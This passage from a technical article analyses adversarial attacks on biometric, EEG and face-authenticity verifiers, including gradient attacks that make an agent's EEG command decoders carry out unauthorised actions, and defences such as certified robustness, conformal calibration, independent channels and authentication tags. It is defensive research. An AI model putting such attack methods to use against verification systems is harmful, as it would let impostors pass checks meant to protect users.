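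Below the margin, the attack slows the fall in the false-accept probability but does not stop it. Barni and Tondi's Theorem 3 gives the best achievable rate of that fall. In this example, the probability falls roughly as 2 to the power −.119n without an attack. If the attacker may change 10 per cent of the symbols, his best option is to start from sequences that already contain about 60 per cent 1s, and the probability then falls roughly as 2 to the power −.029n. The defender therefore needs about four times as many symbols for the same protection.

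Theorem 6 shows that the margin stays the same if both sides know the genuine source only from training sequences, as long as those sequences grow in proportion to n, although the errors may fall more slowly.

Theorem 7 extends the result to attackers who face a limit on the largest change to any symbol. The margin is the longest move needed when the two distributions are matched in order, lowest values first. For the sources in the four-input example, that move is from 0 to 3, so the margin is 3. If the largest change allowed is 2, the true-accept rate for a single input can exceed the FAR by only .2. In a long sequence, however, the attacker can turn at most about 40 per cent of the numbers into 3s, while about 60 per cent of the numbers in a genuine sequence are 3s. By counting the 3s in a long enough sequence, a defender can make both error rates arbitrarily small.

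These theorems assume independent symbols and describe what happens as n grows without limit. Consecutive EEG samples depend heavily on one another, so 8,192 of them provide much less protection than 8,192 independent symbols would.

### What the limit leaves open

The total variation limit applies to everything the verifier examines, and a designer can include things that are hard to copy. Suppose the system asks for a response to one of 100 prompts, chosen uniformly at random each time, and responses to different prompts never look alike. An attacker with recordings for only one prompt has at most a 1% chance of success per attempt. G and A are now joint distributions of prompt and response, and the distance between them is 0.99. An attacker with recordings for all 100 prompts can reduce that distance to zero. A secret the attacker does not know can also keep the distributions apart.

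The attacker may also be unable to change some negatives enough to get them accepted. In the four-input example, if he can change an input by at most 1, a verifier that accepts only 3 keeps the FAR at .1 however well he searches, because he cannot turn a 0 or a 1 into a 3. That protection disappears if he can bypass the sensor and submit a 3 directly.

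## Guarantees for a known perturbation budget

A designer can check every possible change by hand when there are only four possible inputs, but not when a neural network takes 8,192 numbers as input. For the network, the designer needs a certificate, which is a proved limit on how much a perturbation within the budget can change the score. With this certificate, split-conformal calibration also bounds the false-accept rate (FAR) against an attacker who alters the confirmation input.

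### Two worst-case rules

Write x for the negative that the attacker starts from and x̃ for the altered version that he submits, so that ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ε. Suppose the designer can compute two numbers for any input z:

- upper(z), which is at least as high as the score of every input within ε of z
- lower(z), which is at least as low as the score of every input within ε of z

One rule, worst-case calibration, changes the threshold. The designer computes upper for each calibration negative and sets the threshold T by applying the usual split-conformal rule to the results. The verifier accepts x̃ if s(x̃) > T.

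Since x̃ lies within ε of x, its score is at most upper(x), so the attacker can succeed only if upper(x) > T. If x is exchangeable with the calibration negatives, upper(x) is exchangeable with their upper bounds, because the designer applies the same function to all of them. The counting argument for ordinary calibration then gives

Pr[s(x̃) > T] ≤ Pr[upper(x) > T] ≤ α

The other rule, worst-case scoring, keeps the ordinary threshold T₀, which comes from the negatives' own scores. The verifier accepts x̃ only if lower(x̃) > T₀. Distance is the same in both directions, so x lies within ε of x̃, and lower(x̃) is at most s(x). Therefore

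Pr[lower(x̃) > T₀] ≤ Pr[s(x) > T₀] ≤ α

*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) states both rules for a related problem and notes that some attackers' limits are not symmetric. For example, if an attacker can only add to a signal, lower(x̃) has to cover the inputs that x̃ could have come from, which differ from those the attacker could reach from x̃.

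Both proofs hold even if the attacker knows the confirmer, the threshold and the calibration set, and searches for as long as he likes. As with ordinary calibration, they do not cover an attacker who hand-picks the negative he starts from. Worst-case calibration also needs slightly more than Tai's acquisition isolation, which requires only exchangeable scores. The upper bounds must be exchangeable too, and exchangeable inputs ensure this.

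Worst-case calibration does the expensive computing once, in advance, while worst-case scoring repeats it at every confirmation. The two rules become identical if the score has a Lipschitz constant L, meaning that for any two inputs

|s(x) − s(z)| ≤ L × ‖x − z‖

The designer can then use upper(z) = s(z) + Lε and lower(z) = s(z) − Lε. Adding Lε to all calibration scores leaves their order unchanged, so worst-case calibration raises the threshold from T₀ to T₀ + Lε. Worst-case scoring accepts if s(x̃) − Lε > T₀, which is the same condition.

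### The cost in genuine users

Suppose impostors' scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and genuine users' scores are normally distributed with mean 4 and the same standard deviation. The target false-accept rate (FAR) is 0.01, and the attacker can raise any impostor's score by up to ε.

| Largest shift ε | FAR under attack if the threshold stays at 2.33 | Threshold that keeps the FAR at .01 | True-accept rate at that threshold |
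|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .01 | 2.33 | .95 |
| 1 | .09 | 3.33 | .75 |
| 2 | .37 | 4.33 | .37 |
| 3 | .75 | 5.33 | .09 |
| 4 | .95 | 6.33 | .01 |

At a shift of 4, the altered impostors have the same score distribution as genuine users, so the limit on every verifier applies and the true-accept rate cannot exceed the FAR. At smaller shifts, too, no other rule based on this score alone would do better than a threshold. If the attacker always uses the full shift, genuine and impostor scores follow normal distributions of equal spread, and a threshold is the best way to tell those apart. Improving on this would require a different score, one that has a wider gap between genuine users and impostors or moves less under attack.

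The figures in the table are for an exact certificate. If an attacker can move the score by at most 1 but the designer can prove only that it moves by at most 2, the threshold has to be 4.33. The guarantee still holds, with a FAR under attack of about .0004, far below the target. But the true-accept rate is .37 instead of .75, so the system refuses many more genuine users than necessary.

A budget of .08 can make a guarantee hard to achieve. For the linear confirmer that multiplied 8,192 numbers by weights of ±.01, an attack within this budget moved the logit by up to 6.6, while the logit's standard deviation across windows was only .9. For a FAR of .05 and a true-accept rate of .95, the average logits of genuine confirmations and negatives would have to differ by about 3 without an attack and by about 9.5 with one.

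### Calibrating on attacked inputs

Certificates are hard to compute, but the guarantee is lost if the designer replaces upper(x) with the highest score that projected gradient descent (PGD) finds for each calibration negative. PGD gives only a lower bound on the worst case, so the step s(x̃) ≤ upper(x) no longer holds. Suppose an attacker can raise scores by 1 in the normal example, but PGD finds an increase of only 0.5. The threshold is then 2.83, and an attack that achieves the full increase produces a FAR of .034, more than three times the target. If poor gradients keep PGD from raising the scores at all, the FAR is .09.

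Worst-case scoring has the same weakness. A search for the lowest score near x̃ may miss the original negative, and the verifier then accepts an input it should have rejected.

*Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) examines what calibration on attacked data can still offer. Like most of this research, it deals with prediction sets like those in the medical EEG study, where coverage is the probability that the set contains the correct label. For a negative, the correct label is "not confirming", and a false accept means that the set omits it. Coverage of at least 1 − α under attack therefore corresponds to a FAR of at most α, although the papers do not make this translation. Larger prediction sets correspond loosely to more refused confirmations, but no formula converts set size into a true-accept rate.

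Qian and Xing show that coverage rises with the strength of the attack used in calibration. Coverage meets the target, apart from some error terms, when the calibration and test attacks match. Even if the designer does not know the strength of the real attack, coverage can stay within a tolerance band, such as 87 to 93 per cent for a target of 90 per cent, over a range of attack strengths. Calibrating on a stronger attack shifts that range towards stronger attacks without widening it.

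In verification terms, the band is a false-accept rate (FAR) between .07 and .13 for a target of .10. In the normal example, calibrating for a shift of 1 keeps the FAR in that band for real shifts between about .81 and 1.16, and calibrating for a shift of 2 moves the range to between 1.81 and 2.16. Weaker attacks only lower the FAR, so only the upper end of the range matters for limiting false accepts.

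The theory assumes small perturbations and a smooth model, and the experiments use a single-step gradient attack. The result, like Hashmi and colleagues' image detector, gives no guarantee against a stronger attack within the same budget.

### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains how to build networks that come with a certificate. The Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. For a linear layer and Euclidean distance, the constant is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a change in its input.

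For an ordinary trained network, this product is usually far too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but the two layers together return their input unchanged and have a true constant of 1. For ten such pairs of layers in a row, the product is more than a million and the true constant is still 1.

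Lipschitz-bounded networks avoid this by using only layers that cannot enlarge a change in their input. One method uses orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is then 1, and computing the certificate takes no more work than running the network. Training also has to separate the scores of different classes widely, because otherwise the certificates are correct but cover only changes too small to be useful. The method does not apply directly to the standard attention layers used in language models, because they have no finite Lipschitz constant.

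Applying the bound to the logit can also leave a usable threshold when applying it to the score, which the logistic function computes from the logit, does not. Suppose the logit has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the budget is 1, and the ordinary threshold is a score of .95, which is a logit of 2.94. Raising the logit threshold by 1 gives 3.94, or a score of .981, which good confirmations can still reach. The logistic function has a maximum slope of 1/4, so applying the bound to the score would raise the threshold by .25 to 1.20. The verifier would then reject everything, because scores cannot exceed 1.

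In *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) used such networks to produce prediction sets whose coverage guarantee holds under attack. They tested the method on ImageNet, which has 1,000 possible labels, with a Euclidean budget of .02 and a coverage target of 90 per cent. The sets contained 111 labels on average and included the correct one for 97.4 per cent of test images. A competing method based on random noise returned all 1,000 labels. They ran it on only 500 images because it was slow, taking 7.9 seconds per image compared with .012 seconds for the Lipschitz method.

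A list of 111 labels is much shorter than one of 1,000, but it is still long for such a small perturbation budget. On large problems, worst-case guarantees still require long lists, even with a network designed for them.

Massena and colleagues also offer a method for designers who want to keep the ordinary threshold and find out how much damage an attack could do. In verification terms, the designer collects fresh negatives that were not used to set the threshold, counts how many have upper(x) above the threshold, and adds a margin for chance. With a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent, the resulting bound on the FAR holds for every budget at once. If 50 of 1,000 fresh negatives have upper bounds above the threshold at some budget, the bound on the FAR at that budget is a little over .08.

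The fresh negatives are essential. Massena and colleagues found an error similar to overfitting in an earlier guarantee of this kind, and a later paper had repeated it. Their correction uses a separate evaluation set and assumes independent draws.

### Random noise as a certificate

Randomized smoothing produces a certificate for a model of any design, including one with attention layers. The system runs the model many times, each time adding fresh, independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the input, and averages the scores. If the scores lie between 0 and 1 and their true average is p, then moving the input by a Euclidean distance of ε changes Φ⁻¹(p) by at most ε/σ, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The designer can therefore use Φ⁻¹(p) as the score and raise the threshold by ε/σ.

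The system can only estimate p from a finite number of noisy copies, so a valid bound must allow for estimation error. With few copies, the allowance is large, and prediction sets grow until they carry little information.

Zargarbashi and colleagues avoid the average by adding noise only once to each calibration and test input. They then apply ordinary split-conformal calibration at a stricter level α′. Because every input receives noise in the same way, the noisy scores are still exchangeable, and the FAR without an attack is at most α′.

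To see what an attack can do, fix a negative and a threshold, and let p now be the probability that the verifier accepts that negative after adding fresh noise. Moving the negative by ε can raise this probability to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ). The value of p differs between negatives, but this function is concave, so its average over negatives is at most its value at the average p. In verification terms,

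FAR under attack ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α′) + ε/σ)

The designer chooses α′ so that the right-hand side equals the target. For a target of .01, α′ is .0024 if the budget is half of σ and .00044 if the budget equals σ. These levels require at least 420 and 2,200 calibration negatives, compared with 99 for an ordinary target of .01. More noise would allow a less strict level but make genuine confirmations harder to recognise.

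The bound averages over the noise, so the system has to draw new noise after the attacker has chosen an input. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that an attacker can break the guarantee if the noise is fixed. But with fresh noise, the verifier may accept an input and reject the same input a moment later.

On ImageNet, the one-sample method gave prediction sets about as small as those of a leading smoothing method that used 64 to 128 noisy copies per image. With a large model, it processed 5,000 images in just under three minutes, while using 128 copies per image took almost six hours. The experiments included Euclidean budgets of .25, while Lipschitz and formal-verification methods had worked with budgets of about .02. The one-sample method also gave smaller sets than these methods at the lower budgets on CIFAR-10, a simpler image collection, although its large pretrained model may explain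 some of the advantage.

### Certified speaker recognition

Korzh, Karimov and colleagues applied smoothing to voice recordings in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, presented in 2025. Their system makes many noisy copies of a recording, turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the voice, and averages the embeddings. It then finds the enrolled speaker whose stored embedding is closest to that average. The certificate gives a Euclidean radius within which no change to the recording can make a different speaker the closest.

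In the standard setup, the researchers enrolled 1,118 speakers and tested three-second recordings from 118 people. They report certified accuracy, the share of recordings that the system both identifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. Their plots stop at radii between .003 and .015, depending on the settings.

These radii are tiny. A three-second recording at 16 kHz contains 48,000 samples. An L2 change of .003 spread evenly over them alters each sample by about .000014, and a change of .015 alters each by about .00007. The smallest step in a 16-bit recording is about .00003 for a waveform that runs from −1 to 1, so the certified changes range from about half a step to a little over two steps per sample.

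The systems withstood much larger perturbations than their certificates covered when the researchers attacked them with PGD and other methods. A stronger attack might have succeeded, so this does not show that the certificates were loose. The true limit lies between the certified radius and the smallest perturbation found to work.

Smoothing also raised the equal error rate when there was no attack, from .34 to .89 per cent for one model and from 1.17 to 1.40 per cent for another. Computing a certificate took about 30 seconds with one model and 120 seconds with the other, which is too slow for someone waiting to get into an account.

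Korzh and colleagues tested only identification, where the system picks the closest of many speakers, and they say that their certificate does not apply directly to verification. It compares the two closest enrolled speakers, while verification checks whether a voice is close enough to a single reference. The Φ⁻¹ score might still be usable for verification. The system could rescale the similarity to that reference to between 0 and 1, average it over the noise, and raise the threshold on the Φ⁻¹ scale by ε/σ. With their standard noise level of .01 and a budget of .004, the threshold would rise by .4. This should give a valid bound on the FAR, but Korzh and colleagues did not test it, and the true-accept rate could be low.

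### Attackers outside the budget

A real attacker may not keep to the norm that the certificate uses, and *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) shows how much protection can be lost when the attacker's norm is different. A certificate for Euclidean distance r guarantees protection against changes of only r/√d per value, where d is the number of values in the input. An EEG window in Tai's experiments has 8,192 values, so covering a budget of .08 per value requires a Euclidean radius of 7.2. A radius of .25 covers only .0028 per value.

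Some changes are large in every norm but leave the signal looking much the same. Shifting a 10 Hz brain wave by 25 milliseconds changes some samples by 1.4 times the wave's amplitude but leaves an ordinary 10 Hz wave. Korzh and colleagues note that their certificates do not protect against deepfakes, because a cloned voice need not be a small alteration of any recording the attacker started with.

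The designer can extend the guarantee to a wider class of attackers by computing upper(x) over every change those attackers could make, such as all small perturbations combined with all shifts up to 25 milliseconds. The proof of worst-case calibration still holds, but the upper bounds are harder to compute and the threshold rises.

Choosing ε is harder, because neither rule forces an attacker to stay within it. An attacker who injects a signal through the electrodes may have limited power, and the designer could measure how much that power can change the recording. If the attacker has broken into the link between the sensor and the model, any ε smaller than the full range of the data is only a guess about what they will do.

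### Bounds that are true but useless

Bindra (2026), in *When Certificates Fail*, tested a Lipschitz bound on EEGNet, a small neural network for EEG, using recordings from nine people who imagined one of four movements. The bound passed its check for every person at every budget, but a projected gradient descent (PGD) attack with a budget of .25 cut average accuracy by 25.7 percentage points from 59.4 per cent. Bindra concludes that a model can pass a certificate's check and still fail at its task.

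The check was whether the network's output moved by no more than L times the budget. This is always true if L is a valid Lipschitz constant, so passing gives no information about how often the decision changes. Bindra also checked whether the gap between the correct class and its closest rival was large enough that this much movement could not change the decision. By this test, no window had a certified decision at any budget above zero. The fall in accuracy therefore does not contradict the certificate, which had not guaranteed any decisions at those budgets.

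Under worst-case calibration, the same loose bound would make the verifier refuse genuine confirmations. With a very large L, the threshold T₀ + Lε would be above almost every genuine score, so the FAR would stay below α because the verifier accepted almost nobody. A designer who reports the true-accept rate would notice this.

### Certificates for the wrong answer

Attackers can also produce inputs that receive certificates. In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues altered images so that smoothed classifiers mislabelled them with a large certified radius, sometimes larger than the original image's. The changes are hard to see because the attack concentrates them in the parts of the image that matter most to the classifier.

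As Vo and colleagues say, the original certificates were still valid. They started from images that the classifier had labelled correctly and certified. The classifier gives the correct label to every input within the certified radius of the original image and the wrong label to every input within the certified radius of the altered one, so the two regions cannot overlap. Unless a certificate was wrong, which smoothing allows with a small probability, the attacker must have moved the image by at least the sum of the two radii. The attack shows that a change can be invisible to people and still far exceed the certified budget.

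A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, as Brau and colleagues point out. It is therefore not evidence that an input is genuine. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that always chooses the same label with probability .75. This classifier certifies every input, including those it labels incorrectly.

The FAR bound for the two worst-case rules depends on both the certificate, which limits how far a negative's score can move, and calibration on known negatives, which limits how many start close enough to the threshold to reach it. In the normal example with a budget of 1, an attacker has to reach a score of 3.33, and only the 1 per cent of negatives that already score above 2.33 can get there. The bound no longer applies if the attacker can exceed the budget.

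Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers by showing where a successful perturbation cannot be, and recommend that only trusted people see them. Their warning matters if the attacker can exceed the budget. If he stays within it, seeing the certificates does not weaken the FAR bound, because both proofs already assume he can find the best perturbation.

Their broader complaint is that certified robustness may provide "more security theater than actual security". They accept that a partial improvement is still worth having, but worry that people will read "guaranteed" as complete protection and neglect other defences. A designer can reduce that risk by publishing the norm, the budget and the true-accept rate with the promised FAR.

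## Second verifiers, separate channels and secrets

A certificate protects one verifier against small changes. A designer might instead add a second verifier and act only when both accept, hoping that an input altered to fool one will not fool the other.

### Two verifiers reading one signal

Tai tested this idea on the command window. Two separately trained networks decode the same window, and the agent acts only if they agree on the action. The attacker therefore needs a single perturbation that makes both networks decode the same wrong action.

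For each decoder, define the margin as the logit of the strongest rival action minus the logit of the action the attacker wants. The decoder picks the attacker's action once its margin falls below zero. Suppose the attacker changes the input by ε times a direction u, where no entry of u is larger than 1. Tai proves that the attack succeeds if one direction u satisfies this condition for both decoders:

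ε × (rate at which the margin falls along u) > margin + ρ

Here ρ bounds the error from treating the decoder as linear over that distance.

The condition is easy to meet when the input contains thousands of numbers. For example, the logit of the linear confirmer with 8,192 weights of ±.01 moved by 6.6 at a budget of .08. If a second such confirmer has weights with unrelated signs, the two sets of signs agree on about half of the numbers. An attacker who changes only those numbers, with the same budget, raises both logits by about 3.3. For a window that both confirmers scored at .047, both scores rise to .57. The second confirmer only doubles the budget that the attacker needs in this example, and two real verifiers trained to recognise the same signal are probably more alike than these two.

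At a budget of .08, the attack made both of Tai's decoders choose the target action in all 800 windows of one test (95 per cent confidence interval for the rate .995 to 1.000). The user had not meant the target action in any of these windows, and both decoders had read them all correctly before the attack, with an average confidence of .96. Among unauthorised cases in which the attack fooled the first decoder, it also fooled the second in 89 per cent at a budget of .02 and 97 per cent at .04.

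### The chance of fooling both

Tai splits the risk into three factors:

Pr[unauthorised action] = Pr[attack fools the first] × Pr[it fools the second, given that it fools the first] × Pr[the policy executes, given that it fools both]

This is the chain rule of probability, so it holds for any two verifiers. The tempting mistake is to replace the middle factor with the second verifier's overall error rate. If an attack fools each verifier 10 per cent of the time, this would give 1 per cent for both together, which is correct only if the two events are independent. In general, if the attack fools the first with probability p₁ and the second with probability p₂, then

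max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ Pr[attack fools both] ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

The Fréchet bounds limit how often two verifiers can both accept an attack, given each verifier's false-accept rate. If each accepts 10 per cent of attacks, the joint rate can be anywhere from 0 to 10 per cent, because out of a hundred attacks they may accept the same ten or two entirely different sets of ten. If each accepts 90 per cent, the joint rate is at least 80 per cent.

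Tai's decoders tend to make the same mistakes even without an attack. One was wrong on 22.1 per cent of clean windows and the other on 21.2 per cent, and they disagreed on 17.4 per cent. With only two actions, they can disagree only when exactly one is wrong, so both were wrong on (22.1 + 21.2 − 17.4)/2, or about 13 per cent of windows. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on fewer than 5 per cent.

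Tai correctly warns that agreement on clean data does not determine the joint rate under attack, but the results at a budget of .08 do not illustrate this. The attack fooled each decoder almost every time, so by the Fréchet bounds the joint rate must be close to 1. Requiring agreement failed because neither decoder could resist the attack, and it would have failed even if their errors had been unrelated.

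### Training the verifiers to resist

Tai also tried a second decoder trained on windows altered by projected gradient descent (PGD), and an ensemble hardened in a similar way. Both defences refused windows on which their confidence was low. The table gives the share of unauthorised cases in which the agent carried out the target action. The last row counts only the cases in which it did so because of the attack.

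| Attack | One ordinary decoder | Hardened pair | Hardened ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD aimed at the pair | 1.000 | .693 | .590 |
| PGD aimed at the ensemble | .998 | .685 | .692 |
| Band-limited PGD aimed at the ensemble | .832 | .135 | .137 |
| 100 queries that return scores | .407 | .087 | .067 |
| 200 queries that return scores | .433 | .093 | .073 |
| 200 queries that show only whether the agent acts | .067 | .037 | .037 |

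The ensemble is about as weak as the pair, since an attack aimed at the ensemble succeeds 69.2% of the time. Tai compares the two defences using a success rate of 59.0% against the ensemble, which makes it look better than the pair. That lower rate comes from an attack aimed at the pair.

The lower rows show that hardening helps against attackers with less access, although attackers with a better search might succeed more often. Tai calls the pair's result with score queries inconclusive because an interval of .000 to .200 includes zero, but that interval is the range across the ten random seeds. The 95 per cent confidence interval is .047 to .140, which excludes zero.

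The defences also block many legitimate commands. The single decoder carried out the target action in 49.9 per cent of clean cases, as expected with two equally common commands. This fell to 21.8 per cent with the hardened pair and 20.4 per cent with the ensemble, although Tai had set the thresholds for a block rate of 12 per cent. The pair therefore let through roughly 44 per cent of ordinary target commands, compared with 69 per cent of those from an attacker with full access.

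### A channel out of reach

Adding a verifier works much better if it reads a signal that the attacker cannot alter. Suppose the system acts only when both verifiers accept, and the second one reads the untouched signal. Whenever both accept, the second accepts, so

Pr[both accept] ≤ Pr[the second accepts] ≤ α

The last step of the proof applies the split-conformal bound to the second signal, so the bound's usual conditions must hold for that signal. The proof requires no assumptions about the first verifier, so the attacker may fool it every time, and the two verifiers' errors may depend on each other in any way.

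With Tai's confirmation step, the attack on the command window succeeded every time, so the first two factors in the decomposition were 1. The third stayed at .053 because the attack did not touch the confirmation window.

A designer may not know which channel an attacker will control. If both verifiers are calibrated at α, the bound holds when the attacker controls either channel but not both. But genuine users have to pass both checks. If each verifier accepts 90 per cent of genuine inputs, between 80 and 90 per cent will pass both, by the Fréchet bounds.

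With three channels, the designer could require any two to accept. An attacker who controls one channel still needs a false accept from at least one of the other two, which has probability at most 2α. If each channel independently accepts 90 per cent of genuine users, this rule accepts 97.2 per cent of them, while a rule requiring all three channels to accept would accept 72.9 per cent. To guarantee a false-accept rate (FAR) of .01, the designer would calibrate each channel at .005, which would somewhat lower the acceptance rates for genuine users.

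### Adding the scores

Biometric systems that use several traits, such as a face and a fingerprint, often combine the scores into one and compare it with a threshold. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) describes a common belief that an attacker must fake every trait to get past such a system, and proposes that designers test it by simulating a fake of each trait in turn. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, report that later studies had contradicted the belief, finding that faking one trait can be enough if the combination rule does not account for that possibility.

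Suppose a system uses two independent scores, one for each of two traits. Each score is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0 for impostors and 3 for genuine users. The attacker can fake the first trait but not the second.

| Rule | True-accept rate | FAR, no attack | FAR, first score like a genuine user's | FAR, first score as high as the attacker likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
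| Sum of scores at least 3.29 | .97 | .01 | .42 | 1 |
| Both scores at least 1.28 | .92 | .01 | .10 | .10 |
| Both scores at least 2.33 | .56 | .0001 | .007 | .01 |

Without an attack, the sum is the best possible rule for these distributions, because it is equivalent to comparing how likely the two scores are for a genuine user and for an impostor. Under attack, however, a very high first score can make up for any second score, so the untouched channel no longer limits the FAR. If both scores must pass, a high score on one trait cannot make up for a low score on the other.

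Guaranteeing a false-accept rate of at most .01 lowers the true-accept rate from .97 to .56 if the designer has to protect against an attack on either trait. If the designer knows that the second trait is safe, the threshold for the first can be much lower, and the true-accept rate can approach .75.

The studies that Biggio and colleagues discuss assumed that a fake trait scores like a genuine one, as in the fourth column. They compared this assumption with real fakes, including gelatin and latex fingerprints, printed photographs and wearable masks. The fakes' scores mostly fell between those of impostors and those of genuine users, so the assumption overstated the risk. They model a fake's score as

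w × (genuine score) + (1 − w) × (impostor score)

where w varies randomly between 0 and 1. If w is always .5 in the example, the sum rule's FAR is .07 instead of .42.

This gives designers a more realistic estimate for fakes that people hold up to a sensor. But a gradient attack isn't limited to scores between the two distributions and can push a score above any that a genuine user produces, so the last column is the relevant one for such attacks.

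### One weak component in a combined score

*Doctor Trigger* (Lee, Lin et al., 2026) describes a system for checking whether a face circulating online still matches the picture its publisher released. An image can be broken down into waves, each with a strength and a phase (the position of its peaks). Before publication, the publisher slightly shifts some of the phases in a pattern set by a secret key and keeps a private record of the result. To check a copy, the system measures how well its phases match the record (the template score) and how much of the keyed pattern remains (the key score).

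The system can also use the record model, a learned model that combines 75 statistics related to these two scores. A separate detector examines only the image for signs of manipulation.

Lee and colleagues attacked 200 pairs of genuine releases and face swaps using PGD with a budget of 8/255. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen swap looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine release. An AUC of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is chance.

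| PGD aimed at | Template score | Image-only detector | Record model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no attack) | 1.000 | .996 | .999 |
| Template score | .000 | .994 | .081 |
| Image-only detector | .964 | .000 | .926 |
| Both | .124 | .000 | .797 |

Attacking only the template score almost reversed the record model's ranking, because the record model relies on related statistics. The AUC of the image-only detector, which is not part of the record model, barely changed. These AUCs cannot be converted into false-accept rates, because the attack also made the genuine releases look suspicious.

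They tested another attack at fixed thresholds. The attacker makes a face swap and copies the phases of the published picture into it. In the test, the attacker also had a list, taken from the private record, of which phases to copy. On FaceForensics++, a standard collection of manipulated faces, the share of swaps that the template test rejected fell from 99.5 to 6 per cent. The image-only detector still rejected 99.5 per cent, so a rule that required an image to pass both tests would have done the same, but it would also have rejected 15.5 per cent of genuine releases.

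On two other collections, where the image-only detector was already weak, the same rule rejected only 26.5 and 32 per cent of the swaps. Requiring both tests to pass helps only if at least one of them withstands the attack. Both tests read the same image, so an attacker who knows the models can also attack both at once, as the last row of the table shows.

The system's learned decision rule requires two scores to pass, one for consistency with the record and one for the key. It confirmed 84 per cent of the FaceForensics++ swaps that had copied phases. The attacker could copy the keyed pattern from the public picture without the secret key, because the pattern was not tied to the content of the face.

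### A tag that depends on the message

An authentication code prevents this kind of copying by making the mark depend on the message. Suppose the user's device and the verifier share two secret numbers, a and b, each chosen uniformly from 0 to p − 1, where p is prime. The message m is a number in the same range that stands for the requested action. The device sends m together with

tag = a × m + b (mod p)

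where "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. The verifier computes the tag itself and accepts only an exact match.

Suppose the attacker has seen one genuine message m with its tag t, and wants the verifier to accept a different message m′ with a tag t′ of his choice. What he has seen is compatible with every value of a, each paired with one value of b, so all p values of a remain equally likely. The forgery works only if

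t′ − t = a × (m′ − m) (mod p)

Because p is prime and m′ differs from m, exactly one value of a satisfies this equation, so the attacker succeeds with probability 1/p. An attacker who has seen no tags has the same chance, because b is equally likely to be any of the p values.

For example, let p = 11, a = 3 and b = 5. The tag for message 4 is 17 mod 11, or 6. An attacker who sees this tag and wants to send message 5 needs the tag 20 mod 11, or 9. As far as he knows, a could be 0, which would make the tag for message 5 equal to 6, or 1, which would make it 7, and so on through all 11 possible tags.

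This bound assumes no limit on the attacker's perturbations or computing power. The verifier accepts every genuine tag, so it refuses no genuine users. The bound is also consistent with the limit on every verifier. Genuine tags always fit the key and forged ones fit it with probability 1/p, so the total variation distance is at least 1 − 1/p.

The same method can protect a whole EEG window. For a message made of L numbers, m₁ to m_L, the device computes

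tag = m₁a + m₂a² + … + m_L a^L + b (mod p)

A forgery now works only if the value *a* solves a polynomial equation of degree at most L. Such an equation has at most L solutions, so the attacker succeeds with probability at most L/p. For the 8,192 numbers in one of Tai's windows and p = 2⁶¹ − 1, this bound is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵.

If the sensor tags each window as it records it, an attacker on the link between the sensor and the confirmer can no longer edit the window without forging a tag. A false accept then requires either a forgery or an unaltered negative that the confirmer wrongly accepts. If the conditions for split-conformal calibration hold for the unaltered windows,

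FAR ≤ α + L/p

The tag does not help if the attacker injects a signal at the electrodes, because the sensor will then tag the altered recording.

### Fresh challenges

Each pair of secret numbers is safe for only one message. If the device had used the pair in the example for both messages, the attacker could subtract the tags, 9 − 6 = 3, to learn a, then work out b and forge a valid tag for any message. Codes in everyday use avoid this by deriving fresh values from one long-term key, but their guarantee rests on the assumption that nobody can break the underlying cipher or hash function with a realistic amount of computing.

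A long-term key also allows replay. If the message contains only the action, yesterday's tag for that action is still valid today. To prevent this, the verifier sends a random number, called a challenge, with each request, and the device includes it in the message before computing the tag. An old tag then works only if the verifier repeats a challenge. With 2⁶⁴ possible challenges and a million recorded confirmations, the chance of this is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ per attempt. The chance is zero if the verifier never reuses a challenge.

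A valid tag shows that something holding the key tagged this action in response to this challenge, but not that the user wanted the action. An attacker who takes over the device can make it tag any action.

### Faces, voices and brain signals as secrets

The proof requires a secret that the attacker has at most a 1/p chance of guessing, even after everything he has seen. Faces do not meet this requirement, because people show them in public. Some of the fake faces that Biggio and colleagues studied came from photographs taken without the target's cooperation. Voices do not meet it either, because anyone on a phone call can record them. Khazem's bound for a fixed probe no longer applies once the attacker has a photograph of the victim.

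Keeping the signal private would not fully solve the problem. Two recordings of the same face or voice are never identical, so the verifier has to accept a range of inputs, and an attacker with query access can use its scores to search for that range. An authentication code doesn't allow this kind of search, because a tag that is off by one is as wrong as any other. Users can also replace a stolen key, which they can't do with a face.

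EEG is harder to collect from a distance, but Tai's confirmer does not check it for a secret. It only distinguishes left fist from right, and an attacker who wants a particular action knows which one he needs. Even if each user chose in secret which fist meant "yes", the attacker would guess correctly half the time.

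## Designing a confirmation step

The false-accept bound for Tai's confirmer holds only if the attacker cannot alter the confirmation signal, because which fist a person moves is not a secret. The designer has to ensure this through the hardware, and experiments with radio transmitters suggest that an ordinary EEG headset is not enough.

### Keeping the attacker away from the signal

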